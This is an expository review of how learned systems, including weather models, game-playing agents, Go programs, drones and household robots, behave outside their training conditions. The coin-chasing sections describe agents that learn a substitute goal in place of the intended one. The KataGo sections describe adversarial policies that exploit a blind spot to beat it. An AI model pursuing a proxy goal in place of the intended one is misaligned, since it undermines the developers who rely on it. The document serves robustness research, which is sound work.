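For heat, HRES is the worst of the four against ERA5 and the best against HRES-fc0. The same reversal appears over all days, so it has little to do with records. Each model does best against data like its own, because these learned models trained on ERA5 and HRES-fc0 comes from the HRES system. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked each model against its own kind of data, and HRES won on heat. HRES also won when they used the same reference for it and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to ECMWF's current data, so the choice of reference can't explain their whole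 result.

The reference data also determine which days count as records. In Wessel and colleagues' study, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases were in both. The two learned models, which had received further training on HRES-fc0, clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when scored against HRES-fc0, but their results were mixed when scored against ERA5. The researchers therefore also scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The learned models' Brier scores for records were 10% and 7% better than the ensemble's three days ahead, and 19% and 16% better half a day later. These station results are the best evidence that the advantage for heat is real, although the advantage is smaller than when HRES-fc0 is the reference.

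### What remains of the extrapolation problem

After the October studies, it is hard to argue that learned models in general fail beyond local records. But the studies do not show that the models can forecast events stronger than any in their training data, because a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid. A model trained on the whole globe might forecast it by translocation, using what it learned from similar weather elsewhere, as GraphCast seems to have done in Dubai. Some of the records in Wessel and colleagues' study may not have been new to WeatherNext 2 even locally, because they were counted from data up to 2017 and the model was trained on data up to 2021.

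None of the three studies repeats Sun and colleagues' cyclone-removal experiment, and the objections to Zhang and colleagues' test don't explain Sun and colleagues' result. All the FourCastNet copies had the same design and training method and were tested on the same storms. Any tendency to forecast closer to the average, or any effect of choosing extreme storms, should therefore have affected the copies trained on all the data too. The copies differed mainly in whether their training data included strong cyclones. But FourCastNet is an older model that gives single forecasts, and nobody knows whether a newer ensemble model would fail in the same way. Testing this would take a lot of computing. Each of the 25 FourCastNet copies took about a week to train on four powerful graphics processors, which adds up to about 700 processor-days.

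The rainfall model StormGen provides some evidence that a learned model can go beyond the extremes in its training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained it on storms in southeast Texas but withheld 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They gave it the first hours of each withheld storm and asked for extreme continuations. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

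This task was easier than forecasting because the researchers specified in StormGen's input that the storm would be extreme, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that from the weather. Some of the withheld storms may also have had a duration and an intensity that each appeared in the training data, just not together.

A model that makes good daily forecasts can also be bad at estimating how often extremes happen. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a machine learning model on 100 years of simulated weather from a simple physics-based climate model. They then compared its heatwaves with those in 50,000 simulations by the physics-based model. The machine learning model gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves that happen about once a decade, which its training data should have contained several times.

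Its short forecasts were still useful for finding rare events. The researchers used them to identify which of 400 physics-based simulations were heading towards a heatwave, then copied those and dropped others. This gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years. Sun and colleagues suggest adding extreme events simulated this way to the training data of learned weather models, because the historical record lacks events of such strength.

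## Game-playing agents facing new levels, moved goals and unusual opponents

Unlike the weather record, a computer game can supply as many new levels as researchers want. Game-playing programs often learn by reinforcement learning. The program, called the agent, tries actions and receives a numerical reward for some results, such as reaching a goal. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

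In the 2010s, researchers mostly tested agents on the same levels they had trained them on. An agent can pass such a test by memorising a sequence of moves.

### New levels from the same generator

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a simple game, CoinRun, to separate skill from memory. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle or monster. A generator builds each level from a random number and can make about four billion levels, which differ in length, height and number of obstacles.

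The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and gave every agent the same amount of practice. They then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator. The table shows how often agents got the coin, averaged over five training runs.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
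|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Agents' success on their training levels poorly predicted their success on new ones. Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of the new levels. The small network did worst on new levels when trained on the set where its training score was highest. With enough practice, an agent can apparently memorise much of what it needs for 100 levels, though a training set drawn from 100 hospitals would be remarkably varied.

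Success on held-out levels, by contrast, predicts success on further levels very well. The generator makes every level by the same process from a random number, so the levels are very nearly exchangeable. If an agent solves 80% of 10,000 new levels, its success rate over all the levels the generator can make is almost certainly between 79% and 81%. The 299 passes in a row needed to put a failure rate below 1% are also easy to check for in a game, but few developers could collect that many from hospitals.

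The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 16,000 mazes did 12 points worse on new mazes than on familiar ones, and it took 64,000 mazes to nearly close the gap. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets of levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and they needed up to 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Agents with larger networks did better on new levels.

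The 2019 study also shows that progress through a game can be misleading. The researchers trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, and any failure ended the attempt. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The training resembled the usual set-up for Atari games, which were then the most popular test of such agents.

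Researchers still use Procgen in this way. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents on 200 levels of each game and tests them on an unlimited supply of others. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) looks for signs of general skill inside the agent, trying to predict success on new levels from its network's weights. For one set of simple games, the study trained each agent on a single level, because agents trained on several would have scored too close to the average, with no complete failures for the predictor to learn from.

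### A coin that never moved

*DiscoGen* (2026) describes a generated level as a choice of values for a few variables. Anything the generator was not built to vary stays the same in every level, including the held-out ones. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still avoided obstacles and monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

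An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often this would happen by accident, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent ran straight past coins that were not in its way, so its small advantage may have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The best agents in the 2018 study succeeded about 98% of the time with the coin in its usual place.

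Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to run to the wall beside the coin or simply to run right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Part of the network estimated future reward during training, and its estimate was highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. So the two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, running right and reaching the wall, and both had worked on every training level.

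More levels of the same kind could not have revealed the fault. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, a perfect player that heads for the coin and a perfect player that heads right will both get every coin, however many levels they play. They will therefore earn the same rewards in training and the same scores on held-out levels of that kind.

A little variation of the right kind made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at finding it in new places, and a larger share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in another repeat of the experiment, agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. But such extrapolation is not guaranteed. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained one agent with cheese that always lay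 in the top right corner, and others with cheese spread over progressively larger areas around that corner. The agents relied on location unless the area was quite large.

Other versions of the experiment changed the number or appearance of objects instead of their positions. In one game, an agent collected keys and got a reward for each chest it opened. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys at the top of the screen.

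In another game, the agent was trained to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had established whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the developers intended.

### Finding the levels that matter

Levels with a moved goal may have no effect if they are too rare in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested this with three simple maze games, varying the share of such levels from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained in the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games, and 1% in the third.

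Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so rare levels have little effect on it. Suppose the reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner then falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average. Training seldom reaches the exact optimum, so it may well stop with a shortfall that small.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that look for levels on which the agent has high regret:

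regret = best possible reward on a level − the agent's reward on that level

A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere and close to zero regret when the cheese is there. One method keeps a collection of high-regret levels and trains the agent on them more often. Another also makes similar levels by randomly editing the ones in the collection. Both therefore tend to raise the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from its substitute, even if no developer suspects what the substitute is.

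When the cheese was moved in 1% of mazes, all these methods taught the mouse to find it, while ordinary training failed. The most advanced version worked in all three games at every share of altered levels the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000. But it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which is available only for simple games. When the researchers instead estimated that reward from the agent's best past result, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. When chests were scarce, the agent had rarely opened many of them, so the estimate was too low and the method missed the agent's failures.

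These methods also need a game that can produce the revealing levels and reward the agent correctly on them. When the researchers supplied none of these levels for training, the search succeeded only if its random edits could create them.

### An opponent trained to find a weakness

Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they can capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a leading Go program first published in 2019, learned by playing against itself, and it usually searches through possible continuations before each move. It had beaten ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top professionals, and both professionals and amateurs had used it for years as a practice partner. KataGo had therefore faced a huge variety of positions and many strong opponents, but none of these opponents had trained specifically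 to beat it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacking program learned by playing fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could make only legal moves, but it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against that version.

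They trained a second attacker against the repaired version, this time using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The trick also worked against the original version:

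| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most of the games in which it searched 10 million per move, which takes more than an hour each move even on an expensive home computer.

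Human amateurs could beat the attacker. A rating system gives each player one number, much like the single skill value in Recht and colleagues' explanation of accuracy on the line. Such numbers cannot describe a situation in which amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

Two other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though both programs were far stronger than it was. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the program nine stones, a head start that would make a human professional practically unbeatable.

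Without such tricks, KataGo remains very hard to beat. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. But Shin started with a two-stone advantage and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game, the players competed for territory without fierce fighting. KataGo's earlier record therefore predicted its strength in ordinary play reasonably well, but not its results against someone who knew about the ring.

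An average over ordinary games can hide such a weakness. Suppose dangerous rings came up in one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo lost all of those games. Its win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, just as rare mazes barely lower the mouse's average reward. But an opponent who could create a ring in every game would beat KataGo every time.

### Defences against known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the new version beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this version. The attacker won 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

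In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued practice on ring positions, which its developers extended as people found new variants. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a type of network that compares distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's did. They then trained new attackers against each program. The table shows the results when the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move. The figure for December 2023 comes from the *Adversarial policies in Go* website.

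| Defending program | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences. All four attackers used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but practice on one variant did not reliably prepare the programs for another. Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when that version searched 512 positions per move.

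The nine rounds of training are a particularly clear case of varied experience that failed to prepare a system for the next condition. The final version of KataGo could beat the original attacker and those from the first eight rounds. The researchers then trained the next attacker against that final version, using about a quarter of the computing they had used to train the version itself. If they had instead drawn the next attacker at random from the same population as the earlier ones, KataGo's ability to beat those would have been some evidence that it would beat the new one too.

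The defence still helped. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker without access to any version between the original KataGo and the final one. It won 81% of games when the defended KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096 positions. The original attacker had won 97.3% against the undefended KataGo at 4,096. Practice against known attacks can therefore make new ones harder to find or less effective without removing the weakness.

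The vision transformer result makes KataGo's type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents, or against many more attacks. Over their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

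Using less compute to search for failures may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations where a game-playing agent does badly, without training an attacker first. Developers can use it with agents of any design. A situation it finds is a threat only if an opponent can bring it about in a real game, but developers can add it to the agent's training either way.

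## Robots in new wind, with new loads and in unfamiliar rooms

A simulator can give a robot many variations of a task, as a level generator does for a game-playing agent. The robot then has to work in the physical world, which no simulator copies exactly. Real rubber grips differently from simulated rubber, and real motors respond with a delay. A controller, the program that turns sensor readings into movements, can come to depend on details that are true only in the simulator.

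Domain randomisation is a common remedy. Developers build a rough simulation of the robot and its task. They then choose a range for each property that they can't measure exactly or that may change, such as an object's mass, the friction of a surface, the delay before a motor responds, or the colours and lighting in the camera picture. Every practice attempt draws new random values from these ranges, so a trick that works for only one value of friction earns little reward. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world should look like one more draw, and the robot only has to interpolate between conditions it has practised in. This works only if the real values lie inside the ranges and the developers have thought of the properties that matter.

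### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. They varied the cube's size and mass, friction, gravity, motor delays and sensor noise. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² (the real value is 9.8) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. To train a separate network to find the cube in camera images, they varied the lighting, camera angles and materials.

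An algorithm chose the ranges, starting from the researchers' best estimate of each property. It then repeatedly picked one property, set it to one end of its current range and tested the controller there. If average performance was good enough, the algorithm moved that end outwards, and if it was poor, the algorithm moved the end back in. The conditions therefore became more varied only as fast as the controller could handle them.

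In the real test, standard software calculated the moves and the hand only carried them out. A full scramble took 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. Each controller had ten attempts at the same sequence.

| Randomisation in training | Average moves completed | Finished half the sequence | Finished all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
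| Automatic, wider ranges, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, widest ranges, months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |

Wider ranges went with better results, but the last two controllers also had far more training, so only the first two rows are a fair comparison. The cube used for these results had built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the system had to read the angles from camera images instead, the best controller never finished the full sequence.

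The researchers also tested the hand under disturbances they had not simulated. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips each time, but the researchers did not count successes, so we can't say how much performance dropped.

The controller's memory may explain some of this tolerance. In simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, flips slowed down and then sped up again. After they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then became rarer. The varied practice had apparently taught the controller to adjust to the hand and cube it was working with.

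### Wind beyond the training range

A controller without memory can't use the results of its earlier actions to correct later ones, so it can learn only one compromise that works tolerably in most conditions. For example, it has to avoid a manoeuvre that an agile drone could perform if the manoeuvre would crash a sluggish one, because it can't distinguish the two drones.

Neural-Fly corrects its aim in flight. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, flew a drone in a wind tunnel for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s. They used these 12 minutes of data to train a network to predict how the air pushes on the drone:

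force ≈ φ(x) · a

Here x describes the drone's current motion, such as its speed and tilt, and φ(x) is the network's output. The short list of numbers a depends on the wind. To keep wind information out of φ, the researchers trained a second network to predict the wind from φ(x) and penalised φ when the predictions were accurate. In flight, φ stays fixed and the controller continually updates a, using both the drone's distance from its intended path and the gap between the predicted and measured force. Updating a few numbers is fast enough to do between motor commands, but retraining a whole network would be too slow.

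The drone then flew a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide. The table shows its average distance from the intended path, in centimetres. L1 and INDI are existing methods that also adapt in flight, but they estimate the air's force on the drone directly instead of learning a model of it.

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
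| Neural-Fly, network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Non-adaptive controller | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 |

The two strongest winds were outside Neural-Fly's training range. Neural-Fly was still the most accurate of the five controllers at twice the highest wind speed in training, so the light-wind tests correctly identified the best one. They predicted the size of its error less well. A straight line through its results in still air and at 4.2 m/s predicts an error of 5.2 cm at 12.1 m/s, but the actual error was 8.7 cm. The light-wind tests also gave the wrong order for L1 and INDI. L1 was more accurate than INDI up to 4.2 m/s, but its error was twice as large at 12.1 m/s.

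Neural-Fly was less accurate outdoors than in the wind tunnel, even though the wind was within its training range. In a breeze of up to 4.9 m/s, it was off by 7.5 cm on average, about double its error in the tunnel at 4.2 m/s. Outdoors, the drone got its position from GPS, which is less precise than the tunnel's cameras. Poor position readings also make it harder to estimate the force of the air.

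### One controller for many drones

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) varied the drone as well as the forces on it. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors (drones with four propellers) that differed in mass, size, thrust and motor delay, and trained a specialist controller for each. They then trained one small network to imitate all 1,000 specialists without telling it which drone it was flying, so it had to infer this from the drone's responses. A linear formula could recover a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio (the maximum push of its motors relative to its weight) from the network's memory with an R² of 0.95.

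The researchers flew ten real quadrotors with this network, from a 32-gram toy to one weighing 2.4 kg with its load. Typical errors on a fast figure of eight were 17 to 29 cm. On one small drone the error was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a controller trained for that drone alone. A larger drone flew outdoors in a wind of about 7 m/s with gusts up to 10 m/s, and could hover with 1.2 kg of water bottles attached. The network also kept a drone stable after the researchers replaced some of its two-blade propellers with three-blade ones, although all four propellers were identical in every training example. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) describes a navigation system that runs the same network on another drone without retraining.

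Nine of the ten drones had physical properties inside the training ranges, so their success is mostly evidence of interpolation. To test extrapolation, the researchers simulated a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, compared with a maximum of 5 in training. It stayed under control, but its height was off substantially. When they limited its thrust to a ratio of 5, it followed its path very well.

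Some real drones bobbed slowly up and down even though their weight and thrust were within the range used in training. Eschmann and colleagues suspect that velocity measurements reached the network late, and they reproduced the bobbing in simulation by adding a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds. They had varied the motor delay in training, but the measurement delay was the same in every example, like the position of the coin in CoinRun. Generating more simulated drones would therefore not have prepared the network for it.

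### How many homes a household robot needs

Far more things can vary in a home than in a drone, and simulating them all convincingly is hard. Developers of household robots therefore rely heavily on demonstrations, in which people steer real robots through chores. Developers use these demonstrations to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

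To test how much variety such a model needs, the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained versions of its model π0.5 with demonstrations from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations (*π0.5*, 2025). Every version saw the same number of distinct examples, so training on more locations added variety without adding data. The researchers then scored each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not used in training. The tasks were putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and making a bed. Average performance generally improved as the number of locations grew.

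A version trained on data from the test rooms themselves did about as well as the version trained on 104 other locations. Unfamiliarity therefore no longer explained much of the latter version's remaining failures, which were probably due mainly to the difficulty of the chores. But variety in homes wasn't sufficient. Versions trained without data from other robots and the web did much worse, even when their training included the test rooms.

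The researchers also tested robots in three real homes, where they scored about as well as in the mock rooms. That supports using mock rooms as a stand-in, but three homes is a small sample. Even if all three count as passes, the earlier calculation only puts the share of homes where the robot would fail below 63%, and only if the homes were chosen at random. The robots still struggled in some settings, including ones with unfamiliar drawer handles or cabinets that were physically hard for them to open.

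### Near-perfect scores and moved objects

Few research groups can test in a hundred homes, so most compare models on simulated benchmarks. The most widely used is LIBERO, in which a robot arm carries out instructions such as putting a named grocery item into a basket. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists several models with scores between 97% and 99%.

Those scores come from conditions that hardly vary. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, examined the ten tasks that involve picking up a particular object. In six of them, the object was in the same place in all 50 test scenes, less than a millimetre from its position in the training demonstrations.

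In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of LIBERO's scenes and tested ten models. The table gives the average drop for all ten and the success rates of three that had scored well.

| What changed | Average drop (points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
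| Noise in the pictures | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Objects added or moved | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Background | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

π0 and UniVLA differ by one point on the original benchmark. With noisy images, π0 scored 54 points higher than UniVLA, and with a new starting pose, UniVLA scored 44 points higher than π0. The benchmark scores could not have predicted either difference, and robustness to noise did not predict robustness to a new pose.

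The average drop for reworded instructions was small because the scene alone had always been enough to identify the task. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero and the robot usually went for the original object.

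In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same behavior. In their examples, a robot reached for the place where a bottle of salad dressing usually stood even after they had removed the bottle, and carried out its usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. OpenVLA and π0 scored above 90% on the standard test but 0% when objects were in new positions. π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

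This looks inconsistent with the 70.4% that π0 achieved in LIBERO-Plus when objects were added or moved. Part of the explanation is that the LIBERO-Plus figure combines adding irrelevant objects, which hardly affected π0, with moving the target, which lowered its success considerably. Distance matters too, since Zhou and colleagues found that success collapsed only when an object was moved past a certain point.

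Changes were also more harmful together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose one change leaves a model with 60% of its usual successes and another leaves it with 80%. If the effects were independent, both together would leave 48%. When Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, its results were consistently worse than independence predicts. Testing one change at a time can therefore overestimate how well a robot will perform in a real room, where the camera, the lighting and the objects are all different.

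Training on varied scenes helped with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 demonstrations with altered scenes and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The same software produced the training and test variations, so even the large gain is closer to success on new variations of a familiar kind than to success in a new home.

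### What newer models gained, and how they can lose it

Models improved quickly on these tests in 2026. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 came first of fourteen models on LIBERO-Plus with 84.6%. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) was still weakest with changed camera positions (69.7%) and starting poses (66.0%), but scored 98.3% with changed lighting. By October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% overall and 96.2% with new starting poses, so that weakness was not permanent. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects were still a problem.

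A model with a high score in the standard setup could still get almost any score when conditions changed. Ide and colleagues moved the target object by 4 to 12 cm. They kept only the positions where a third model succeeded at least 75% of the time, to avoid positions that no robot could manage.

| Model | Standard positions | Moved object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |

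π0.5 scored 67 points higher than the other model on moved objects. Its broad training, which included many real homes, may explain the advantage, but the models also differ in design, so the comparison can't show whether training was the cause.

Even π0.5's result depended on a setting outside the model, the number of planned movements the robot carries out before looking at the scene again. Both models in the table used ten. With its default of 50, which gives the robot fewer chances to correct its aim, π0.5 succeeded on only 40.2% of the moved objects.

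Further training can also reduce robustness without affecting the standard test score. Ide and colleagues gave π0.5 extra training on single tasks, as a company might before using a robot for one job. On one task, its success rate stayed at 100% with objects in their standard positions but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% when objects were moved. The success rate with moved objects fell in all 21 combinations of task and training recipe they tried. Results from varied tests therefore apply only to the version of the model that was tested. If developers train it further on a narrow set of examples, they need to repeat the varied tests as well as the standard one.

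### Lists of possible changes

A taxonomy, an organised list of the ways a scene can differ, helps testers decide which changes to try. LIBERO-Plus divides its seven kinds of change into 21 narrower ones, such as the camera's distance, angle and position around the table, and grades the resulting tests by difficulty. A developer can use such a list to see which changes a robot's past tests don't cover.

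A list of test conditions leaves out changes nobody anticipated, and LIBERO-Plus itself contained one. Ide and colleagues report that in 85% of its test scenes, the software had added its own settings to the instruction, so a robot might receive a request for soup followed by a string of camera parameters. Removing this text raised the success of two small SmolVLA models by up to 52 points, but changed that of the other eight models, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, by at most 8 points. The large drops for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT in the table above therefore stand, but a comparison that included SmolVLA would have been badly misleading.

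### Checking simulated tests against real ones

Simulated tests are easy to run, and researchers sometimes check whether they predict real results. Akkaya and colleagues did this with a simpler task, in which the robot hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another. For each controller, they ran 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones, and counted the successes in a row in each trial, up to 50.

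| Randomisation in training | Simulated successes | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, very large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The five controllers with automatic ranges are in the same order in both columns. After the same amount of training, the one with hand-set ranges did slightly better than the "large" controller in simulation but about a fifth as well on the real hand.

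The design of the simulated test explains much of this. Its conditions came from the hand-set ranges, so they were familiar to the controller trained on those ranges. None of the other controllers had trained on that particular set, so for them the test was closer to a held-out condition and better predicted how they would rank on the real hand. The simulated scores still greatly overestimated how many successes each controller would achieve there.

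Results from tests on real robots can go out of date too. In earlier work, a controller averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. When Akkaya and colleagues ran it again, it averaged 4.0, presumably because they had changed the hand and its surroundings. Both averages are rough because each comes from only ten trials, but the drop is large.

Real trials in several places provide the most direct evidence, but they are also the most expensive. *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes RoboArena, which varies the rooms and testers by running its tests at seven institutions that use the same type of robot.

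### Predicting failure from edited pictures

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a real robot's failures in new conditions without running it in them. (Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses on purpose.) Their robot arm picked up objects and put them elsewhere, and was trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects and positions. It succeeded about 65% of the time. Perhaps surprisingly, raising the table by a few centimetres reduced its success to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference.

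Their method, RoboART, works in four steps:

1. Take camera pictures from the start of ordinary attempts.
2. Have an image generator edit them to show a change, such as a person beside the table, and have a second AI model reject poor edits.
3. Feed the edited pictures to the robot's controller and measure how far its internal representation of each one is from those of ordinary pictures.
4. Count the share of edited pictures whose distance exceeds a threshold, and predict that the robot will fail that often.

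The researchers set the threshold to match the robot's known failure rate. If the robot fails in 35% of ordinary attempts, the threshold is set to flag about 35% of ordinary pictures. If the same threshold flags 90% of the edited pictures, the predicted success rate is 10%.

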